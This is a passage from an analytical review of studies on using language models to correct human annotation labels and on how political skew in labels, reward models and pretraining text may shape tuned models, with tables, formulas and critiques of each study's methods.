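The model receives the item and a written standard. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* pipeline, the model gets nearly the same guideline as the human annotators, up to eight labelled pairs of answers as examples, and notes on the new pair, including how controversial it is. A developer can show the model the human label and ask it to confirm or replace that label, or hide the label and use software to compare the two judgements afterwards.

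*Clean First, Align Later* tested a version in which GPT-4o scored both answers in a pair. If the answer that the annotator had rejected scored higher, the software treated the label as wrong on that basis alone and either deleted the pair or flipped the label.

*RLTHF* (2025) trained the corrector on the same labels it was going to correct. The study fitted a reward model to all the human labels in two preference datasets, then flipped every label that the reward model contradicted. This changed 25% of the labels in a set of chatbot conversations and 20% in a set of summaries, and the rest of the study treated the flipped versions as ground truth. A reward model learns the most common pattern in its training labels, so the procedure resembles a majority vote across similar items, and annotators with unusual preferences probably have the most labels flipped. Models trained on the flipped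 versions improved more than models trained on the originals, which suggests that many of the flips corrected real mistakes. However, that comparison tested overall quality, and political questions may have had little effect on the result.

### Errors that do not average out

Careless errors by different people tend to cancel. If five annotators each get 20% of items wrong, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong only about 6% of the time. Asking one model five times achieves much less, because it mostly repeats itself. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the error in one label and $\rho$ for the correlation between the errors in any two labels of the same item. The error in an average of $n$ labels then has the variance

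$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

When errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as labels are added. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the variance never falls below half its original size.

Labelling more items doesn't correct a model's systematic errors. A model that mistakes calls for tighter borders for hatred will keep doing so however many posts it labels, and a classifier trained on its labels will learn the same mistake. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on model labels were more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 39% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Developers who send only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would therefore miss more of these errors.

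Using several models instead of one helps only to the extent that they make different errors. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 come from different companies, yet both marked far more comments about border control as anti-immigrant than people did.

### Agreement with human annotators

Good evidence also favours model labels. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) compared three models from 2024 with individual annotators on four tasks: rating the toxicity of social media posts, the toxicity of Wikipedia comments, the offensiveness of online comments and the politeness of emails. Each model labelled each text under three differently worded prompts.

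Disagreement among annotators about a text was by far the best predictor of whether a model matched an annotator. Gender, race and education mattered little, with estimates from 0.46 to 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 means no tendency to match one of two groups more than the other. The models matched white annotators slightly more on offensiveness and politeness, but non-white annotators slightly more on the toxicity of social media posts.

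This counts against the idea that models always reproduce the majority group's view. But Brown and colleagues did not test annotators' politics, and a model can agree with two groups about equally often overall while still making one-sided errors. For example, its labels could match conservatives' labels on crime and progressives' labels on immigration.

Newer models have done well on political texts. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science papers with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and labelled the same texts themselves from the same written instructions. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their chance-corrected agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and the agreement of every model but the oldest with the researchers was between 0.47 and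 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

People and models also struggled with the same texts. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third researcher's label about 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed about a text, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. A model used to correct labels would therefore contradict a careful person's label about three times as often on a divisive text as on a clear one. A rule that flips labels whenever the model disagrees would disproportionately change the labels most likely to reflect a legitimate difference of opinion.

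Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement between models to find hard cases and unclear instructions, which people then review. When they rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved as well. When some texts remain ambiguous, they would report a range. For example, if 30% of posts are clearly hateful and another 15% are ambiguous, the hateful share is 30% to 45%.

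GPT-5.5 helped draft the original instructions, so they may have suited the models. The main results still held with three sets of instructions written by earlier researchers. The comparison did not separate errors that favour the left from errors that favour the right.

### Comments under German party videos

Hakimi and colleagues also found that model labels were good on average. Classifiers trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 beat classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels in three of four comparisons, at about a tenth of the cost, with human majority labels as the standard. Their data also allow a comparison by party. These are the shares marked anti-immigrant among the 5,000 comments that both people and models labelled, using the two-question prompt:

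| Party whose video drew the comments | Comments | People | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 1,792 | 23.3% | 28.1% | 36.5% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 1,435 | 24.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 844 | 21.6% | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| Die Linke (left) | 622 | 20.7% | 22.8% | 31.4% |
| Greens | 229 | 19.2% | 15.7% | 28.9% |
| FDP (free-market liberal) | 78 | 25.6% | 32.1% | 37.2% |

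People's rates were fairly flat, at 19% to 26%. In the full set of 25,974 comments, the models' rate for comments under CDU/CSU videos was 24.9% to 37.6%, depending on the model and prompt. This was the highest rate among the four parties with the most comments, though the FDP's 400 comments sometimes had a higher rate.

These differences are weak evidence of political skew. The models saw only the comments, so they could not react to the party's name. Opponents as well as supporters comment on a party's videos, and Hakimi and colleagues suggest that CDU/CSU videos simply deal with migration more often. The gaps also do not follow a left–right order. GPT-5.2 exceeded the human rate by about 7 points under both CDU/CSU and SPD videos, but by only 5 under AfD videos. The researchers also included extra comments that GPT-5.2 had marked anti-immigrant in an earlier pass, which probably widened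 the gaps.

The independent expert who relabelled 120 comments agreed with the human majority on 88% of them and with Qwen3.5 on 76%. In 26 of the expert's 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had marked the comment anti-immigrant and the expert had not. According to the expert's notes, some of these comments contained no clear reference to immigrants, while others supported restricting immigration without demeaning anyone. Errors on the second group are politically one-sided, because they teach a classifier to flag people for wanting less immigration.

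Some of that skew may come from the guideline given to both people and models, which lists demands for stricter borders among the signs that a comment portrays immigrants negatively. The guideline would have contributed to the skew if the models applied this list more literally than people did.

### Social desirability and attempts to fix it with prompts

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small models for social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the most acceptable answer instead of the most accurate one. The models, each with 7 billion parameters, labelled tweets on six tasks, and Kotte judged their answers against the human labels that came with the tweets. In the hate-speech task, human annotators had labelled 43% of the tweets hateful.

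| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | Estimated share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's estimate is exactly right only because its two kinds of error cancelled out. On offensive language, it missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Kotte suggests that some models avoid applying an unpleasant label, while others apply it too readily to avoid seeming permissive. That explanation is plausible but untested, since the models also differed in their data and training.

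On 280 tweets about abortion, the models erred in the same direction. People had labeled 67.5% of the tweets as opposed to abortion, while Zephyr labeled 27.9% that way and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labeled 43.9%. The models classed many of the tweets they missed as taking no side. This understates the conservative position, but because most of the tweets were conservative, this one topic cannot show whether the models avoid strong opinions in general or conservative ones in particular. Repeating the test on a topic where most tweets take the progressive side would help to separate the two.

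Kotte then tried three other prompts. One stressed safety and fairness, one described the model as a deterministic function, and one let the model reason before answering. Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion fell to 37.1% with the safety prompt and 38.2% with the function prompt, but rose to 53.9% with the reasoning prompt. Reasoning lowered Qwen2.5's estimate to 40.7%, making it less accurate. No combination of model and prompt came within 13 points of the human figure.

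None of these prompts explained what counts as opposing abortion. Hakimi and colleagues had more success by asking two questions instead of one. On comments about welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2's rate had been 28.7 points above people's, and the change cut the gap to 0.7 points. It did not narrow the gap on comments about border control, which went from 45 points to 49.

### Judgements of ideology in news

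BiasLab's comparison with GPT-4o counted how often labels matched. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, instead estimated how far an article's label shifts when its tone towards one topic becomes more positive by one standard deviation. The study used 9,830 articles from AllSides, an American site whose experts rate news as left, centre or right, and coded those ratings as 0, 1 and 2.

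A more positive tone towards Donald Trump moved the experts' labels to the right by 0.043 and those of Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, by 0.106. The labels of GPT-4o-mini, which had extra training on expert labels, moved by 0.045. Models without this extra training also tended to exaggerate the leftward effect of a more positive tone towards Democrats. If used to correct labels, such a model might relabel a conservative article as left-wing because the article criticises Trump.

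Llama also measured the articles' tone. If it misread an article, the mistake could affect both the tone score and the ideology label, which may have inflated Llama's result. The trained model's closeness to the experts is less surprising, since it had learned from their labels. It was also the most accurate model, but higher accuracy did not always mean less reliance on tone towards Trump. Llama was more accurate than the untrained GPT-4o-mini but relied more on tone.

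### Changing only the name

A more direct test keeps the text the same and changes its stated author. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They presented each statement without a party name and with each of four party names, as in "We [Greens] stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Four models, none newer than 2024, classed the statements as positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

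Naming the Greens raised the chance that the language models would give a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the centre-left SPÖ raised it by 6.7. Naming the far-right FPÖ lowered it by 15.9 points and raised the chance of a "negative" label by 17.2. Ten human coders in an earlier experiment had reacted only to the Greens and the FPÖ. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers analysed the language models' labels with a statistical model closer to the one used for the human coders, naming the Greens raised "positive" labels by 46 points, compared with 22 for the human coders.

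A party's name can help a reader interpret a vague phrase. Someone who knows the FPÖ can reasonably guess that "modern and objective" means fewer immigrants. But if the written standard is to label only what the words express, the name should not change the label. A model that relies on the name would then overrule annotators who had followed the instructions.

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. Seven models judged, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive or negative about the politician named. They rated identical sentences more positively when the politician was left-wing, centre-left or centrist than when the politician was right-wing or far-right. The difference was greater in larger models.

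Replacing politicians' names with invented ones matched for gender, birth year and country removed most of the difference. Elbouanani and colleagues take this as confirmation that politics was the main cause, but an invented name also removes everything else a model has learned about the real politician, including scandals and criminal convictions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of party. Invented names may still be useful as a remedy, because they made the models more consistent and usually slightly more accurate. In van der Velden and colleagues' study of human readers, hiding the party's name did not reduce the influence of politics.

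The effect extends beyond parties to nationality. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that different models judged statements very similarly when no source was given. Every model agreed less with the statements when they were attributed to Chinese authors, and the drop was especially clear in a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A developer's nationality therefore does not reliably predict the direction of its model's bias.

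Developers have since replaced the models in the Austrian and European experiments, so these effects may be larger or smaller today. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) describes a more complete design, in which every post appears under the name of each of three Spanish party leaders and also anonymously. The researchers first checked whether the model recognised the leaders, because a model that doesn't recognise them could appear impartial. The models in this study simulate members of the public, but the same design would work for a model that corrects labels.

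### Opposite errors behind one average

Average accuracy can conceal a large political skew. The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a corrector that is too strict about attacks on a left-wing party and too lenient about attacks on a right-wing one:

| Invented example | Attacks on the left-wing party | Attacks on the right-wing party | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
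| Truly abusive | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Abusive posts missed | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Posts labelled abusive | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The corrector flags the correct overall share of posts as abusive and is equally accurate for both parties. But it flags twice as many attacks on the left-wing party as on the other party, although the two sets are equally abusive. Swapping the two columns would produce an equally large skew in the other direction. A correct overall share and equal accuracy could also hide errors in an automated grader that a company uses to score political bias.

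Real data contain milder versions of this. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 marked 63% of the comments about Islam as anti-immigrant and the annotators marked 66%, but they agreed on only half of the comments. The large errors on border control barely affected the overall results, because that topic made up about 1% of the test comments. Leaving those comments out changed the classifiers' scores by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

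A random sample of human labels can reveal a model's error rates, which more model labels cannot do. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests this approach on people's choices between chatbot answers, using human labels for 10% of the data to adjust the model's results on the rest. With exact values for the $m$, $s$ and $c$ in Chen and colleagues' formula (the shares marked positive, caught and cleared), the range for the true share narrows to a single figure:

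$$\theta=\frac{m+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

For Mistral's hate-speech labels, $m$ is 0.752, $s$ is 0.949 and $c$ is 0.396. The formula gives 43%, which matches the human figure. The adjustment corrects the overall percentage but does not fix any of the wrong labels in the training data.

It can also miss a political skew if the developer estimates $s$ and $c$ for all posts together. In the invented example, the corrector catches 83% of the abusive posts and clears 93% of the harmless ones, which seems good. But it catches all the abusive attacks on the left-wing party and only 67% of those on the right-wing party. The human sample therefore has to be large enough to measure each side separately, which is difficult for rare topics. Hakimi and colleagues had human labels for only 51 comments about border control.

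## Whose opinions tuned models reflect, and whether the labels are the cause

A skew in corrected labels matters most if it reaches the finished model. Researchers who measure the political opinions in models' answers have usually found a lean to the left, but it is hard to show that labels caused it. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. They then train it further on people's example answers and preferences to produce a tuned model. A political lean can enter at either stage, and label correction is only one part of the second.

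### Comparing models with survey respondents

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual way to compare a model's opinions with the public's. The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls on subjects such as guns, privacy and personal relationships. Using Pew's data on its respondents, they calculated how each of 60 groups of Americans had answered. They then put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the researchers treated the probabilities of answer letters such as "A", "B" and "C" as the model's distribution of opinions.

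To compare a model's distribution $M$ with a group's distribution $G$ on a question with $N$ ordered answers, they calculated

$$1-\frac{W(M,G)}{N-1}$$

and averaged the result over all the questions. $W$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one place adds 0.1 to it. A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical. A score of 0 means that the model always gives the answer at one end of the scale and the group always gives the answer at the other.

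Suppose a poll asks whether gun laws should be much stricter, somewhat stricter, somewhat looser or much looser. In this invented case, liberals split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across the four answers, and conservatives split the opposite way. A model that always answers "much stricter" is one place away from 30% of the liberals, two places from 20% and three places from 10%. The distance is therefore 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, and the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. Less decisive models score higher:

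| Model's answers, from "much stricter" to "much looser" | Score with liberals | Score with conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

By this measure, a model that always picks the liberals' most common answer is less similar to liberals than a model that picks at random is. But it also has the widest gap in the table between its scores for liberals and conservatives. If tuning makes a slightly left-leaning model more decisive, both scores can fall while the gap between them grows.

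Something like this happened to OpenAI's models. The table gives Santurkar and colleagues' scores for eight of the nine models, with each base model above its tuned successors:

| Model | Conservatives | Liberals | Liberals minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.773 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.707 | 0.715 | +0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.748 | 0.767 | +0.019 |
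| text-davinci-003 | 0.683 | 0.721 | +0.038 |
| ada (OpenAI, small base) | 0.810 | 0.798 | −0.012 |
| text-ada-001 | 0.707 | 0.696 | −0.011 |
| j1-grande (AI21, base) | 0.800 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.780 | 0.788 | +0.008 |

The tuned model, text-davinci-003, reflected the opinions of both conservatives and liberals less closely than davinci did, and the drop was larger for conservatives. The score fell by 0.090 for conservatives and 0.053 for liberals.

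OpenAI's tuned models best matched the opinions of liberal, well-educated and well-paid groups. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that these groups resembled the annotators OpenAI had described for its earlier model InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. However, OpenAI has not published who labelled the data for its commercial models, and the researchers say they therefore cannot trace the shift to the annotators.

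Results from the other models also complicate that explanation. OpenAI's small tuned model, text-ada-001, scored much lower than its base model with both groups, but the gap between the groups barely changed. Santurkar and colleagues describe AI21's tuned model as similar to the base models because it still matched moderates best. But its gap moved 0.022 towards liberals, more than half the shift in OpenAI's flagship model. AI21 had published very little about its training, so even its "base" model may have had some tuning.

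Part of the shift may come from the model becoming more decisive. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approving of Joe Biden. Real liberals are far more divided. Annotators who preferred clear answers to hesitant ones could have taught the model to be this decisive, which would have made any lean in the base model more visible. Liberal annotators could also have produced the same pattern by preferring liberal answers. The lean varied by subject, and on religion text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives.

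### Even splits and answer order

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, doubt that such scores measure opinions at all. They asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that the order and lettering of the answer options strongly affected the results. When they averaged each base model's answers over many orders, the answers split almost evenly on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

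Tuned models' answers were further from an even split, but still closer to it than to those of the American population. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

A model that answers almost at random will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. In the Pew polls, people on low incomes are closer to an even split than other income groups, and moderates are closer than liberals or conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models matched these groups best. People aged 65 and over are further from an even split than any other age group, and all nine models matched them poorly.

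This is a convincing explanation of the base models' scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the leftward shift after tuning could be an artefact too, but the evidence for that is weaker. Santurkar and colleagues got the same results when they repeated their analysis with the answers in different orders. Also, a model answering almost at random would match liberals more closely than conservatives, as text-davinci-003 did, only if liberals were more evenly divided in their opinions. The base models did answer almost at random, and they did not match liberals more closely.

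Answer order still affects small models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the answers moved the average response of a 3.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such shifts may partly cancel if liberal answers come first on some questions and last on others. But the political gap for text-davinci-003 was only 0.038, and the shifts would have to cancel almost completely for a gap that small to be measurable in a model this sensitive to order.

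A newer test found a somewhat larger gap. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) put 1,506 Pew questions to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The model scored 0.717 with liberals and 0.660 with conservatives, a gap of 0.057. By party, it scored 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans. OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, so these figures describe an older system. The test also covered only the tuned model, and without the same test on GPT-4.1's base model, nobody can tell how much of the gap tuning added.

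All these scores depend on which letter a model would print first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite research showing that this letter may not match the opinion the model expresses in ordinary text. For example, a chatbot that would choose "much stricter" in a poll might give a user a balanced account of gun laws.

### Why reward models seemed to match other people

If annotators' opinions shape tuned models, those opinions should also appear in reward models, which developers train directly on preference labels. Elle gave 493 of the Pew questions to seven openly available reward models, mostly in the third quarter of 2024. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, rather than educated liberals. They also matched people earning under $30,000 relatively well, and people at either political extreme badly.

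The ranking of political parties by how well a model matched them was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. The average correlation for education levels was only 0.42, so the result about less-educated people depends more on which reward models a researcher tests.

Elle's method may explain much of the conflict with Santurkar and colleagues' results. Elle had to convert the reward models' scores into percentages, using the same exponential rule as the Bradley–Terry formula: each answer's share is $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all the answers, where $r$ is its score. Suppose one reward model scores four answers at 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1, and another scores them at 2, 1, 0 and −1. Both put the answers in the same order, but the converted percentages differ greatly:

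| Scores | Converted percentages |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 29%, 26%, 24%, 21% |
| 2, 1, 0, −1 | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% |

The first model would appear to match evenly divided groups, whichever answer it preferred. Low-income Americans are such a group, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Elle compared groups by rank as well as by raw score, but ranking them after the conversion does not remove this effect.

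Another test suggests that the result depends more on the method than on the choice of models. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) examined three existing reward models, two of which, UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, appear to be among Elle's seven. Fulay and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. So the same reward models can seem left-leaning when researchers compare opposing statements, and closest to less-educated Southerners when they compare distributions of survey answers.

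The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because less-educated Southerners include many Democrats and many Republicans. The comparison of statements is probably the better guide to what a chatbot will learn, since training with a reward model depends on which answers score higher than others. However, GPT-3.5 may have written more persuasive statements for one side, and a reward model might have responded to the writing rather than the politics.

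### Training on facts alone

Fulay and colleagues then removed preference labels from the process. They trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones:

1. They took three datasets of correct and incorrect answers, on science, on facts from Wikipedia, and on common misconceptions and other difficult questions. They added a fourth dataset of about 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by language models.
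2. They searched all four for political content, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of each of the others, and left it out.
3. They trained three sizes of a base model called Pythia on each dataset, making 12 combinations, and repeated each one five times with different portions of the data.
4. They scored the 13,855 pairs of political statements with the resulting models.

Left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations. The gap usually grew with model size.

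This weakens the explanation that left-leaning annotators prefer left-leaning answers and the reward model learns this preference from them. Here, nobody had compared political answers for the training data, and the labels recorded only whether a statement was true. A developer who responded to a left-leaning reward model by removing left-leaning annotators might be trying to correct a skew those annotators had not caused.

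The result could have several other explanations. For example, false statements and right-leaning statements might both contain more words such as "not". Fulay and colleagues tested this by training a much simpler model that only counted three-word sequences. This model showed a similar lean on the machine-written facts, so style may explain the result for that dataset, but it showed no consistent match on the other three. Their search for political content may also have missed some, since people disagree about what counts as political.

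Another possibility is that some of the left-leaning statements were more accurate, though people on the right would often dispute this. The results by topic give this explanation mixed support. Models trained on facts gave left-leaning statements about 0.23 points more reward on labour unions, but gave right-leaning statements about 0.15 points more on the death penalty and about 0.03 more on taxation. A dataset of scientific facts could not settle questions about the death penalty or taxation. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open and suggest that the models may have learned political associations from their original training text.

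The experiment also does not rule out an effect from annotators' politics. The three existing reward models were trained on real preference labels, and annotators' opinions may have added to any lean the models already had. Reward models use different scales, so comparing the raw gaps would not show how much those opinions added.

### What models learn before tuning

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for political associations in the training text itself. They sampled documents from the training data of three openly documented model families, including The Pile, which was used to train Pythia. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and when they disagreed, a second judgement from one of them decided the label.

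In The Pile, 4.5% of the sampled documents leaned left and 1.8% leaned right, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. The other collections for training base models had ratios between 1.7 and 2.3. Pythia had already been trained on The Pile when Fulay and colleagues trained it on facts, so the original text is a plausible source of the lean they found.

In a test on news articles that people had labelled, the classifier identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. If it made the same errors on training data, the true imbalance would be larger than the reported one. But news articles differ from most web pages, and every count depends on what the language model classifies as "left-leaning".

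Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the training data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The correlation was 0.88, and most base models already showed the pattern before any tuning. With only eight issues, the evidence is suggestive at best. A third factor, such as the general popularity of environmental protection in written English, might explain both the positions in the documents and the models' answers.

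The tuning data were even more lopsided. For the open model OLMo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 among the example answers and by 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. However, political documents of either kind made up less than 3% of each set. The counts also do not show which way the preference data push a model, because that depends on which answers annotators preferred. If they had rejected most of the left-leaning answers, the data would push a model to the right.

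Experiments can separate the two stages more directly by holding the labels fixed and changing the model that learns from them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with identical preference data and settings. They then used each reward model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

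Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and friendship. The same difference appeared in the models before any preference training. It narrowed as training went on but remained after 77,000 preference pairs. About 100,000 pairs largely closed the gap in one set of experiments. Two reward models from another team still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a method that deliberately preserves more of the original model.

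Freedom and love do not correspond to right and left, so this experiment doesn't measure the size of any political effect. But it shows that identical labels can produce reward models with different values. An auditor who finds that two companies' models differ politically therefore can't assume that their annotators or correctors differed.

There is also evidence that tuning adds its own slant. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that in six of seven model families, tuning moved answers on geopolitics towards the developer's country or region, and that the base models were often much more neutral. Favouring a country differs from leaning left or right, and tuning includes much more than annotators' preferences. But the result is a reason not to attribute every slant in a finished model to its pretraining text.

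### Small changes in the training answers

Tuning can also shift a model's political views when the examples hardly mention politics. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 extra training on small sets of questions and answers, then repeated the Pew comparison. One set had answers to 200 economics questions, written in a dry academic style from a free-market view, and another had answers to the same questions from a left-wing view. Two more sets had 100 conversations about music. The answers in one suggested a conservative, working-class fan of country music, and those in the other suggested a progressive fan of pop, indie and hip-hop.

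| Extra training | Score with Democrats | Score with Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.709 | 0.662 | +0.05 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.701 | 0.628 | +0.07 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.710 | 0.703 | +0.01 |
| Left-coded music | 0.696 | 0.620 | +0.08 |
| Right-coded music | 0.619 | 0.677 | −0.06 |

The gap between a model's match with Democrats and its match with Republicans does not show which match changed. Tuning GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics data moved it closer to Republicans without weakening its match with Democrats. Tuning it on right-coded music data shifted the balance further toward Republicans, but mainly by moving the model away from Democrats. Both left-coded sets moved the model further from Republicans and slightly further from Democrats. A company could therefore reduce a political gap by representing one side better or by representing the other worse.

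The researchers' own measure gave similar results. They had GPT-4.1 rate answers on subjects such as criminal justice and education from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Left-leaning economics moved the average by 0.17 and right-leaning economics by −0.19. Fifty answers that explained individual workplace problems in terms of wider social structures moved it left by 0.15. The study had no right-leaning workplace set, so it can't show whether one would move a model equally far to the right.

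These experiments changed the answers that a model learned to imitate, not annotators' labels, but preference labels also teach a model which answers to give. If a corrector consistently overruled annotators who preferred one style of workplace advice, the effect might spread to questions about crime or immigration, and anyone who checked only the explicitly political labels would miss it.

A real correction would probably have a much weaker effect, because every example in these small sets pointed the same way and GPT-4.1 was trained on each set four times. In a separate test, Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary ones about programming and everyday tasks. The leftward shift fell by about half, and the rightward shift almost disappeared. They suggest that the rightward shift shrank more because that training went against the model's existing lean.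 If so, equally strong corrections in opposite directions could shift the finished model by different amounts.

### Training on liberal or conservative ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, came closer to testing annotators' politics directly. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety training, so that some would be offensive.

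Conservatives rated the answers about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did. The two groups' toxicity ratings did not differ significantly, but men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate versions of seven models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, using equal numbers from each group. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Averaged over the seven models, the versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, which the paper describes as an improvement of about 5 percentage points. The two groups of models did not differ significantly in toxicity.

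This is direct evidence that changing who rates the answers can change a model, even when the questions and answers stay the same. The effect was small, and it appeared in emotional awareness but not in toxicity. The versions compared had learned only from ratings of emotional awareness, so the result doesn't show that liberals' and conservatives' ratings of toxicity would produce equally toxic models.

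A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the finished models. Its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time, but its standard could still favour one side. "More emotionally aware" here means more aware according to GPT-4o-mini and the experts who checked it. Conservatives had seen more emotional awareness than liberals in the same original answers, so a conservative panel might have ranked the finished models differently. Having liberal and conservative panels each score both versions blind would have shown whether the advantage depended on the judge.

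The same study compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters. These figures show how much each rule reduced toxicity relative to a model without the extra training:

| Rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

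Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that discarding it makes models less safe. The amount of data may explain part of the pattern. The study had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement would leave only about 260 to learn from. With about three raters per answer and a five-point scale, many answers would also have had no majority.

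The number of ratings can't be the whole explanation, though. Averaging the ratings and using a single rater's both leave one rating per answer, but averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.146 for a single rater. Averaging probably did better because it cancels some of the raters' individual errors while still reflecting divided opinions. An answer that one person considers harmless and another very toxic gets a rating in the middle of the scale.

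How the ratings were combined affected toxicity more than whether they came from women or men. Moving from majority voting to keeping every rating changed toxicity by 0.084, whereas training on women's instead of men's ratings changed it by 0.035. A developer who balanced the annotator pool and then took majority votes could lose more than the balancing had gained, at least on this measure.

Lower toxicity does not show that a model is politically balanced, however, because a model could become less toxic by refusing to criticise anyone or by refusing to criticise just one side. Ali and colleagues did not measure the finished models' political opinions, and all their prompts concerned gender. Because liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in their toxicity ratings, majority voting may have discarded dissenting ratings from both sides about equally often in this dataset. On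 posts where the two sides differ sharply, majority voting could have a political effect that this experiment could not detect.

### The missing comparison

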